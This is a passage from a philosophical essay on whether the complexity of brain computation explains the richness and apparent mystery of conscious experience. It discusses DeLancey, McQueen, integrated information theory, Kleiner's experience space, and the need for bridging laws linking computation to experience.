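In an appendix, DeLancey offers a proof of a weaker principle about descriptions instead of explanations: nobody can identify a description as a consequence of a much simpler theory without adding at least the difference in complexity. To apply this to explanation, he assumes that anyone who explains something must be able to "produce or identify the relevant description". McQueen thinks this requirement is much too strict. Quantum theory could never meet it, because even a complete account of the starting conditions doesn't generally determine the result of a measurement. Ordinary explanations don't meet it either, since a fire investigator can explain why a house burned down without describing the path of every flame.

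McQueen also finds gaps in the proof of the weaker principle. DeLancey assumes that a description can't be more complex than the theory and other resources that are enough to identify it. But, as with any deterministic program, the limit on a later state's complexity also includes the bits needed to specify how much time has passed. McQueen points out that after a long time, the final state can therefore be more complex than the initial state and the laws together.

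That limit also applies to the state of the entire universe, whereas a brain is a small system that interacts with its surroundings. As the physicist Max Tegmark argued in 1996, part of the universe can be more complex than the whole.

DeLancey could close these gaps by counting the time and the brain's location as further information. The time hardly matters. Even in Planck times, an extremely small unit from physics, the age of the universe takes only a little over 200 bits to write down. The location could take far more. Let E be everything that someone needs, in addition to the theory T, to print a description of P. Since T, E and a short piece of joining code make up a program that prints P,

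K(E) ≥ K(P) − K(T) − constant

This version of the principle is true, but E need not contain anything that would make experience less mysterious. For the photons, E is essentially the list of results. For a brain, it might include the connections between its neurons, the signals it has received and its location. People lack this kind of information about every storm and stomach too, but they don't conclude that a physical account of weather or digestion leaves something out.

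### How complex experience is

McQueen also objects that DeLancey never estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of an experience or of a theory of consciousness. DeLancey lists many processes involved in fear, including neural activity, a faster heartbeat and slower digestion. The list shows that fear is complicated in the everyday sense, but not how long its shortest description would be. DeLancey could argue that most possible states of a billion neurons have no short description, so a brain having an experience is probably in a complex state. But the same argument applies to a brain having no experience.

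In *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, Nichols and Grantham also argue that consciousness is complex, but their evidence comes from neuropsychology. They conclude that it has a complex structure, like an organ, and therefore probably evolved as an adaptation. *Is Phenomenal Consciousness a Complex Structure?* replies that their argument doesn't establish this. Even if they are right, an organ with many specialised parts need not have high Kolmogorov complexity, so their conclusion wouldn't supply the estimate that DeLancey needs.

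DeLancey predicts that simpler experiences should be less mysterious. His main example is the experience of adding numbers. McQueen objects that DeLancey doesn't show that adding is less complex than seeing red, and McQueen can't see why adding should be less mysterious.

Philip Goff has argued that experiences like adding pose a serious problem for physicalism too. *Does cognitive phenomenology support dualism* describes his argument as a variation on Mary's room. The argument uses Kripke's invented operation "quus", which gives the same answers as plus if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Goff asks whether Mary, who knows all the physical facts about someone, could know that they experience plus and not quus. If she couldn't, the experience of adding can't be fully described in physical terms either, and DeLancey's prediction fails unless adding is also very complex.

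Colour raises a similar difficulty. Philosophers who want to show how mysterious experience is tend to choose something like a plain red patch rather than a busy street, although the street contains far more detail. DeLancey can answer that both seem mysterious because the brain events involved in seeing them are far too complex for anyone to grasp. But adding happens in the same kind of brain, so a complete description of it would presumably be too long to grasp as well, and adding does not seem mysterious in the same way.

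### A system simple enough to grasp

DeLancey thinks integrated information theory (IIT) supports his view, and writes that "all the arguments of this book are consequences of IIT". McQueen argues that it supports the other side. His example is a feedback dyad, a system of two units that each affect the other. In the version of IIT he uses, a set of weighted points in a space with many dimensions represents each experience. The dyad has at most three points, one for each unit and one for the pair, and working them out takes only a couple of pages. According to IIT, this is a complete description of the dyad's experience. Anyone can learn it, but learning it doesn't tell them what it is like to be the dyad.

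The description of someone seeing red would have many more points and dimensions, but it would be the same kind of description. McQueen doesn't see how a larger set of points could reveal how red looks. He concludes that if IIT is true, it strengthens the knowledge argument against replies like DeLancey's.

DeLancey could say that the dyad has no experience, so there is nothing to know about what it is like. He would then have to give up IIT's support, because the theory attributes a little experience to the dyad. He could also say that small cases are a poor guide to large ones, since nobody who studied a single neuron would guess that billions of them could follow a conversation. But scientists can explain how more neurons help with that, for instance by storing and comparing words. They have no similar account of how more points would help Mary know what red looks like.

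DeLancey's *Philosophy CV* lists a 2022 talk called "IIT entails the Complexity of Consciousness Hypothesis" and a 2023 talk on Kolmogorov complexity and consciousness, but no published reply to McQueen.

### Hard to describe and hard to explain

Mary's theoretical understanding doesn't grow when she leaves the room. If knowing what red is like meant grasping a billion-bit description, she still couldn't know it after seeing a tomato. DeLancey can answer that L limits only what she understands in theory, and that her visual system can enter a state much too complex for her to describe. This is reasonable, but it relies on the difference between being in a state and having a description of it, which other physicalists appeal to without mentioning complexity.

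Grzankowski and Tye argue in *What Acquaintance Teaches* that Mary can know what red is like only if her knowledge is suitably connected to her own acquaintance with red. On another view, she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new information. Aydede and Güzeldere use a theory of information in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection* to explain what is special about the concepts people apply to their own experiences. DeLancey says he doesn't want to add any of these strategies to his own. Their advantage over his is that they could apply to an experience of any complexity. If the dyad is conscious, for example, they could explain why its short description doesn't tell us what its experience is like.

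If complexity were the only obstacle, partial information should give Mary partial knowledge. A forecaster with a small fraction of the data on a storm can still say roughly where it is heading. Mary can learn that red looks more like orange than like green, but this doesn't seem to give her even a rough idea of how red looks. *An empirical case against materialism* similarly argues that physical phenomena always allow some abstract, formal description, while the qualities of experience seem impossible to describe this way at all. If they were merely very complex, such a description should capture at least part of them.

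Complexity does help to explain why people can't fully describe their experiences. A more detailed experience will usually lose more information when someone reports it, and Ji and colleagues understand ineffability as this kind of loss. DeLancey also gives a good reason to be wary of the intuition that no amount of physical information would be enough to know what an experience is like, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "knowledge intuition". Nobody has ever grasped as much information as a complete description of a brain would contain, so nobody knows what grasping it would be like.

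This may be enough for someone who already accepts physicalism. Perry (2001), in *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, starts from that position and asks only whether the arguments about Mary, zombies and pain give a reason to abandon it. To block the argument about Mary for such a reader, DeLancey needs to show only that Mary might be missing some physical information.

But the length of a description doesn't explain why there is any experience to describe. Suppose Mary had unlimited memory and worked out H₂ exactly. DeLancey thinks she would then find that nothing was missing, but he doesn't show this for even one simple experience. Even with a complete physical description of a brain seeing red, she would need a bridging law to infer which experience, if any, goes with it.

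## The missing theory linking experience to computation

A bridging law specifies which experience, if any, goes with a given physical or computational state. Anyone who compares the complexity of a computation with the richness of an experience relies on one. Suppose researchers calculate that a woman's brain activity takes 5,000 bits to describe when she faces a wall and 50,000 when she faces a street. Both figures measure her brain activity, so to conclude that her experience of the street is richer, the researchers need a reason to think that the extra 45,000 bits affect what she experiences.

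A complete law would have to specify which computation matters, since a brain runs many at once and, on a loose enough definition, even a rock runs all of them. It would also need a way to describe experience, such as a list of colours and their positions, because nobody can calculate an experience's complexity without first writing the experience down in some form. Then it would have to match computations with experiences. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that we need a theory that tells us which outwardly observable properties of a system determine whether it has an experience and, if so, which one. The post adds that if a program leaves any aspect of an experience undetermined, the experience can't simply be the running of that program.

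Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, cites a list of at least 39 theories of consciousness and says that most explain only whether something is conscious. Such a theory gives the same result for the wall and the street, because the woman is conscious of both.

### Swapped colours

A hypothetical machine's state is a row of ten cells, each containing 0 or 1. Two of its states are 0000000000 and 0110110001. The Lempel-Ziv method cuts the first into four pieces and the second into six, so the second is more complex. The table shows what the machine would experience under four possible bridging laws, where R is a red patch and G is a green one.

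| Law | Experience in state 0000000000 | Experience in state 0110110001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each 0 is a red patch and each 1 is a green patch | RRRRRRRRRR | RGGRGGRRRG |
| 2. Each 0 is a green patch and each 1 is a red patch | GGGGGGGGGG | GRRGRRGGGR |
| 3. As law 1, but only the first cell matters | R | R |
| 4. As law 1, but with these two experiences exchanged | RGGRGGRRRG | RRRRRRRRRR |

Laws 1 and 2 assign different colours to every patch but the same richness to each experience. Swapping R and G throughout doesn't change where the Lempel-Ziv method divides the sequence, so the two experiences have four and six pieces under either law. Their Kolmogorov complexities can change by at most the length of a short instruction to swap the letters. The claim that richness tracks complexity could therefore be true under both laws, and no measurement of complexity could show which law is correct.

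Law 3 makes the two experiences equally rich, and law 4 gives the simpler state the richer experience. Each state's complexity is the same whichever law holds, so it is no reason to prefer law 1 to law 3 or law 4. Someone who expects the second state to bring a richer experience has already assumed a law that carries the state's detail over into the experience.

Rob Bensinger describes a similar case in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a LessWrong post about how an artificial reasoner could connect its data with the physical world. If an AI examined its own transistors under a microscope, it would find that each had a positive or negative voltage. It might be able to match these voltages with a pattern of 1s and 0s it found by introspection, but it would still have to work out whether a positive voltage went with a 1 or a 0.

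The colours people see are less symmetrical than 1s and 0s. Pure yellow looks much lighter than pure blue, for instance, so someone who saw blue where others saw yellow would probably describe lemons as dark. A swap can go unnoticed only if it preserves all the relations between colours that people can report.

### Kleiner's experience space

*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2020) shows how to work out which swaps would go unnoticed. Kleiner defines qualia as aspects of experience that researchers have no reasonable way to identify across different people. Two people can both call the sky "blue" without being able to check that it looks the same to them. But each can recognise and label colours they have seen before, and they can agree on relations between colours, for example that orange is more like red than like green. Kleiner calls the set of labels, together with these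 relations, the experience space, E.

A relabelling s replaces each label with another while keeping all the relations. If d(e₁, e₂) is how different two colours look, then for every pair of colours

d(s(e₁), s(e₂)) = d(e₁, e₂)

Mathematicians call such a change an automorphism of E, or a symmetry. Kleiner writes [e] for the set of all labels that could replace e in this way. If [e] has several members, a person's reports can't show which of those experiences the person is having.

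For the ten-cell machine, E contains only red and green, and the only relation is that they differ. Swapping them preserves that relation, so [red] = {red, green}. If everyone also agreed that red was warmer than green, the swap would break this second relation, and [red] would contain only red. For human colours, scientists have measured which changes look continuous, how colours mix, and how different they look. They represent the results as a curved three-dimensional space. A relabelling has to preserve every distance in that space, so the number of possible relabellings depends on the measurements.

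Even if [red] has only one member, this doesn't fully settle how red looks, because Kleiner assumes, as colour scientists usually do, that everyone in the group has the same set of possible colour experiences. Without that assumption, one person's warmer colour could be a quality nobody else had experienced, and all the relations could still match.

Richness is easier to compare between people than the particular colours they see. Swapping colours never merges two colours into one or splits one into two, so it can turn ten red patches into ten green ones but not into a mixture. Two people can therefore agree on how many different colours an experience contains without knowing whether they see the same ones. Researchers can study richness without first solving the problem of swapped colours, at least for the detail that people's labels capture.

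Kleiner includes the brain by describing a person with a pair (e, p), where e is an experience and p is a physical state. A theory's laws select which pairs, or sequences of pairs, can occur. He proves that these laws must have a symmetry that keeps their content from depending on anyone's choice of labels, much as general relativity doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. He compares his framework to Lagrangian mechanics, a general method for writing down physical theories that doesn't provide any particular law. His framework similarly specifies the form a bridging law should take, but theorists still have to find the law.

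### Matching structures

One way to look for the law is to match relations between brain states with relations between experiences. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) examines the view that the structure of experience mirrors a structure in the brain. On this view, if brain state a is closer to b than to c, the experience that goes with a should be more like b's than c's. This can rule out a huge number of possible laws. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten brain states with ten colours, but if no two pairs of brain states are the same distance apart, and the colours have the same pattern of distances, only one of those ways preserves the distances.

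We can measure the distance between two states of the ten-cell machine by counting the cells that differ, and the distance between two experiences by counting the patches that differ. Laws 1 and 2 preserve every distance, while laws 3 and 4 do not. But preserving distances isn't enough to establish the richness claim. A law that swaps the colours only for cells 2, 3, 5, 6 and 10 also preserves every distance. It gives 0000000000 the experience RGGRGGRRRG and 0110110001 ten red patches, so the simpler state brings the richer experience. To exclude this law, a theorist also has to match the relations within each state to those within the experience. If two patches look alike exactly when their cells contain the same digit, the more complex state does bring the richer experience, although this doesn't settle which digit goes with which colour. But the match between brain and experience is an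 assumption, which Kleiner criticises.

Theorists also have to choose which structure in the brain to match with the structure of experience, such as anatomical connections, causal influences or patterns of activity. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* argues that researchers can't avoid using people's reports to measure the structure of experience, so they can reliably match it only with a neural structure that systematically affects how people behave in the experiments. This requirement would usefully exclude brain activity that makes no difference to what anyone says or does. It would also exclude any experience that people can't report, so if Block is right that such experience exists, the method would miss some of the richness of experience.

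A more basic objection goes back to the mathematician Max Newman, who raised it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Suppose a theory's only claim is that some relation arranges your experiences in a certain structure. If you have enough experiences, such a relation always exists, because anyone can define one by listing which experiences it connects. So the theory implies nothing about your experiences except how many there are.

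Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* points out that this problem threatens integrated information theory (IIT), which calculates a mathematical structure for each system but doesn't say what the structure means in terms of experience. Chalmers calls translating the structure into those terms IIT's "Rosetta Stone problem". *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) considers how structural methods could complement IIT.

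Kleiner's solution to Newman's problem requires each relation in the structure to correspond to something in experience. For example, a mathematical relation of similarity between red and orange must correspond to a felt similarity. The felt similarity must remain through every change in experience that preserves the relation, and disappear in every change that breaks it. A theory that meets this condition specifies more than the number of experiences. But the solution can't always distinguish between structures that have no symmetries. It also assumes that the elements of the structure are qualities of experience, so it doesn't derive those qualities from the relations between them.

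Some structuralists reply that a quality is just its place in a structure. Laws 1 and 2 would then describe the same experiences in different words, and a complete account of structure would include everything about richness. *Are observers reducible to structures?* (2023) rejects this view, arguing that the structure of an observer could also occur in other physical quantities, where it would have no experience.

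### Simple bridges and simple worlds

Physical theories describe atoms and fields, while a person's own data are colours, sounds and feelings. Bensinger calls this mismatch a "type error" and a guess about how to connect the two a bridge hypothesis. In his toy example, a reasoner called Cai sees a series of cyan, magenta and yellow patches. Cai supposes that it is a tile in a grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that each patch shows the state of a neighbouring tile. On one hypothesis, each shade always produces the same colour, but the tiles' laws have several exceptions. On another, the tiles follow a single simple law, but a grey tile to the north looks the way a black one normally does. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they make different predictions about what it will see next.

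Cai therefore has to balance the simplicity of the physical laws against the simplicity of the bridge. Bensinger says that if bridges could be arbitrarily complicated, the universe might consist of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridges had to be extremely simple, the physical world would consist of objects shaped like mental states. His follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, warns that a reasoner might penalise one kind of complexity too heavily relative to the other.

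Mitchell Porter, another contributor to LessWrong, objects that computational descriptions lack the terms needed to talk about qualia. These descriptions refer to things with states and to how one state causes another. Porter thinks people can understand a word like "pain" only because they have been conscious, so a description without such words leaves qualia out. One reply is that a description can include something without using its usual name, just as a list of the thousand brightest objects in the night sky can include Venus without mentioning the Evening Star. The missing words therefore don't prove that qualia are missing. But to work out someone's qualia from the description, one would still need to know which parts refer to qualia.

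Porter also thinks a complete law must be exact. Suppose a flash of red occurs when 1,000 copies of some molecule take part in a process, but not when only one does. The law must specify what happens with 234 or 569 copies. Even if the experience appears gradually, Porter argues, each degree of it would still be definite. This requirement is a problem for a law that uses Kolmogorov complexity, which has an exact value only relative to a chosen programming language. If richness were exactly Kolmogorov complexity, one language would have to be the correct one for measuring it.

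Others on the forum have debated whether simplicity counts against all computational bridges. The argument that it does starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n. A program that predicts someone's experiences would need to contain the laws of physics, the person's location and a bridge. A physical bridge might derive the experience directly from the brain's electromagnetic field. A computational bridge would have to find a physical pattern, interpret it as logic gates, interpret the gates as machine code, and so on. If this took 20 more bits, the computational theory would get about a millionth of the physical theory's weight.

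Computationalists can answer that one short definition of implementation might cover all these layers, although nobody has found a definition that everyone accepts. A computational bridge could also be simpler than a physical one if minds often moved between different kinds of hardware, because it could stay the same while a physical bridge might need a new clause for each material.

A theory that needs more assumptions to link experience to physical processes could still be better if it fit the data better, but it is hard to see what data would settle this dispute. Suppose engineers altered the electromagnetic field in someone's brain without changing its computation. The person would say that nothing had changed, but someone who thinks experience depends on the field could reply that the person was mistaken.

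A preference for short bridges also gives little support to the claim about richness. It counts against law 4, which needs extra bits to specify the exchange. But law 3, which makes the two experiences equally rich, is about as short as law 1. Laws 1 and 2 are equally short, so simplicity can't determine the colours either.

### Identities, illusions and basic laws

Some physicalists think an identity removes the need for a bridging law. Water is H₂O, so no further law has to explain why water occurs wherever there is H₂O. Likewise, if seeing red is a certain brain process or computation, no law has to connect the two. Bensinger treats identities as one kind of bridge hypothesis, because we still have to find out which things are identical. An identity theorist can say that laws 1 and 2 for the ten-cell machine can't both be possible, but would still have to find out which one is true.

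An identity theorist takes the richness claim to mean that richness is a particular kind of complexity. They have to specify the measure of complexity and give a reason to accept the identity. Scientists identified heat with the motion of molecules because this explained many things that heat does, such as making gases expand. An identity between richness and complexity would similarly have to explain facts about experience, such as why people can distinguish more things in a street than on a wall.

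IIT includes the most detailed identity of this kind, between the cause-effect structure of a system and the structure of its experience. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, find a tension between the claim by IIT's proponents that experience exists in the fullest sense, with physical things existing only in relation to it, and their attempt to account for experience in physical terms. Signorelli and colleagues add that IIT relies on introspection and reasoning to identify the essential properties of experience, without a proper method for describing it. This matters for richness because researchers can't check whether two structures are identical if they have a careful description of only one.

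Illusionists deny that people have the qualia that philosophers find puzzling. They think science only has to explain why people judge that they have them, which requires no special law. On this view, the richness claim means that people judge their experience to be richer when their brains perform more complex computations. Researchers can test this, but it could easily be false, because a brain needs very little information to represent a scene as "full of detail everywhere". Research on peripheral vision suggests that the brain may do something like this.

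*Physics and science* (2020) reports a common objection to illusionism, that being under an illusion already feels like something. Illusionists can answer that by "illusion" they mean a mistaken judgement, which need not feel like anything. Someone who finds this answer implausible will think the revised richness claim changes the subject, since it is no longer about what the street is like for the woman who sees it.

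Chalmers accepts that there must be bridging laws and thinks some of them are basic. According to *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026), he believes the world contains phenomenal properties as well as the physical properties that science recognises. Basic laws would connect the two kinds of property, and nothing deeper would explain those laws. The richness claim could be one of these laws or follow from them. But the laws could have been different, so Chalmers needs evidence that the claim holds in our world and can't establish it just by analysing what complexity and richness are.

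### Testing a bridging law

The evidence for a bridging law comes from what people say and do, which the brain's computation produces. In *Falsification and consciousness* (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel work out what this implies for testing theories of consciousness. Researchers test a theory by using it to predict a person's experience from brain data, and comparing that prediction with the experience they infer from the person's reports or other behaviour. If the two disagree, the test counts against the theory.

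Suppose a theory makes richness proportional to running time. Padding a simulation of the woman's brain with steps that cancel out changes the theory's prediction but not her reports, so what we infer from the reports stays the same. The theory must therefore be wrong about at least one of the two versions. If such a substitution is always possible, the theory fails before anyone does an experiment. If a theory instead equates richness with the complexity of the reports, the prediction and the inference always change together, and no experiment could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think the first problem affects many current theories, including some that the unfolding argument doesn't target.

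A defender can avoid the first problem by limiting the claim to human brains, where nobody can swap one algorithm for another and keep every report the same. This protects the claim that richness and complexity are correlated in people, but not a general law, which also has to cover the padded simulation.

Replacing neurons with chips wouldn't be a neutral test either. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* describes what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls an "audience problem" for Chalmers's thought experiment. People who doubt that a silicon brain would be conscious have no reason to trust the reports of someone whose brain is half silicon.

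Reports also contain much less information than experience seems to. Kleiner suggests that a good account of the structure of experience could help, as a map helps a hiker. A hiker who measures the angles between three landmarks can find their exact position, because the map supplies the rest of the information. Similarly, a few answers might be enough to identify the precise shade someone sees. But researchers would have to build this account from earlier reports, so any experience that people never report would be missing from it.

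Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, points out that consciousness might still seem mysterious even after scientists have a theory of it. That wouldn't stop them from finding out whether richness tracks complexity. He also thinks our limited access to consciousness may make it hard to choose between competing theories, which is a more serious problem for the claim that richness tracks complexity. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that science can't answer questions about what experience is like, because it has to take a third-person perspective. The paper accepts research on the brain activity that accompanies experience, so even on this view researchers could study whether more complex brain activity goes with reports of richer experience.

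When the woman turns from the wall to the street, researchers can compare her two reports without knowing whether red looks the same to her as it does to them. They only have to assume that the two reports are about equally reliable, which is reasonable when a healthy person gives them a few seconds apart. The assumption is weaker if they compare her with someone who has taken a psychedelic drug. A mouse gives no verbal reports, so to compare her with one, they would have to decide which parts of its behaviour show how much it experiences.
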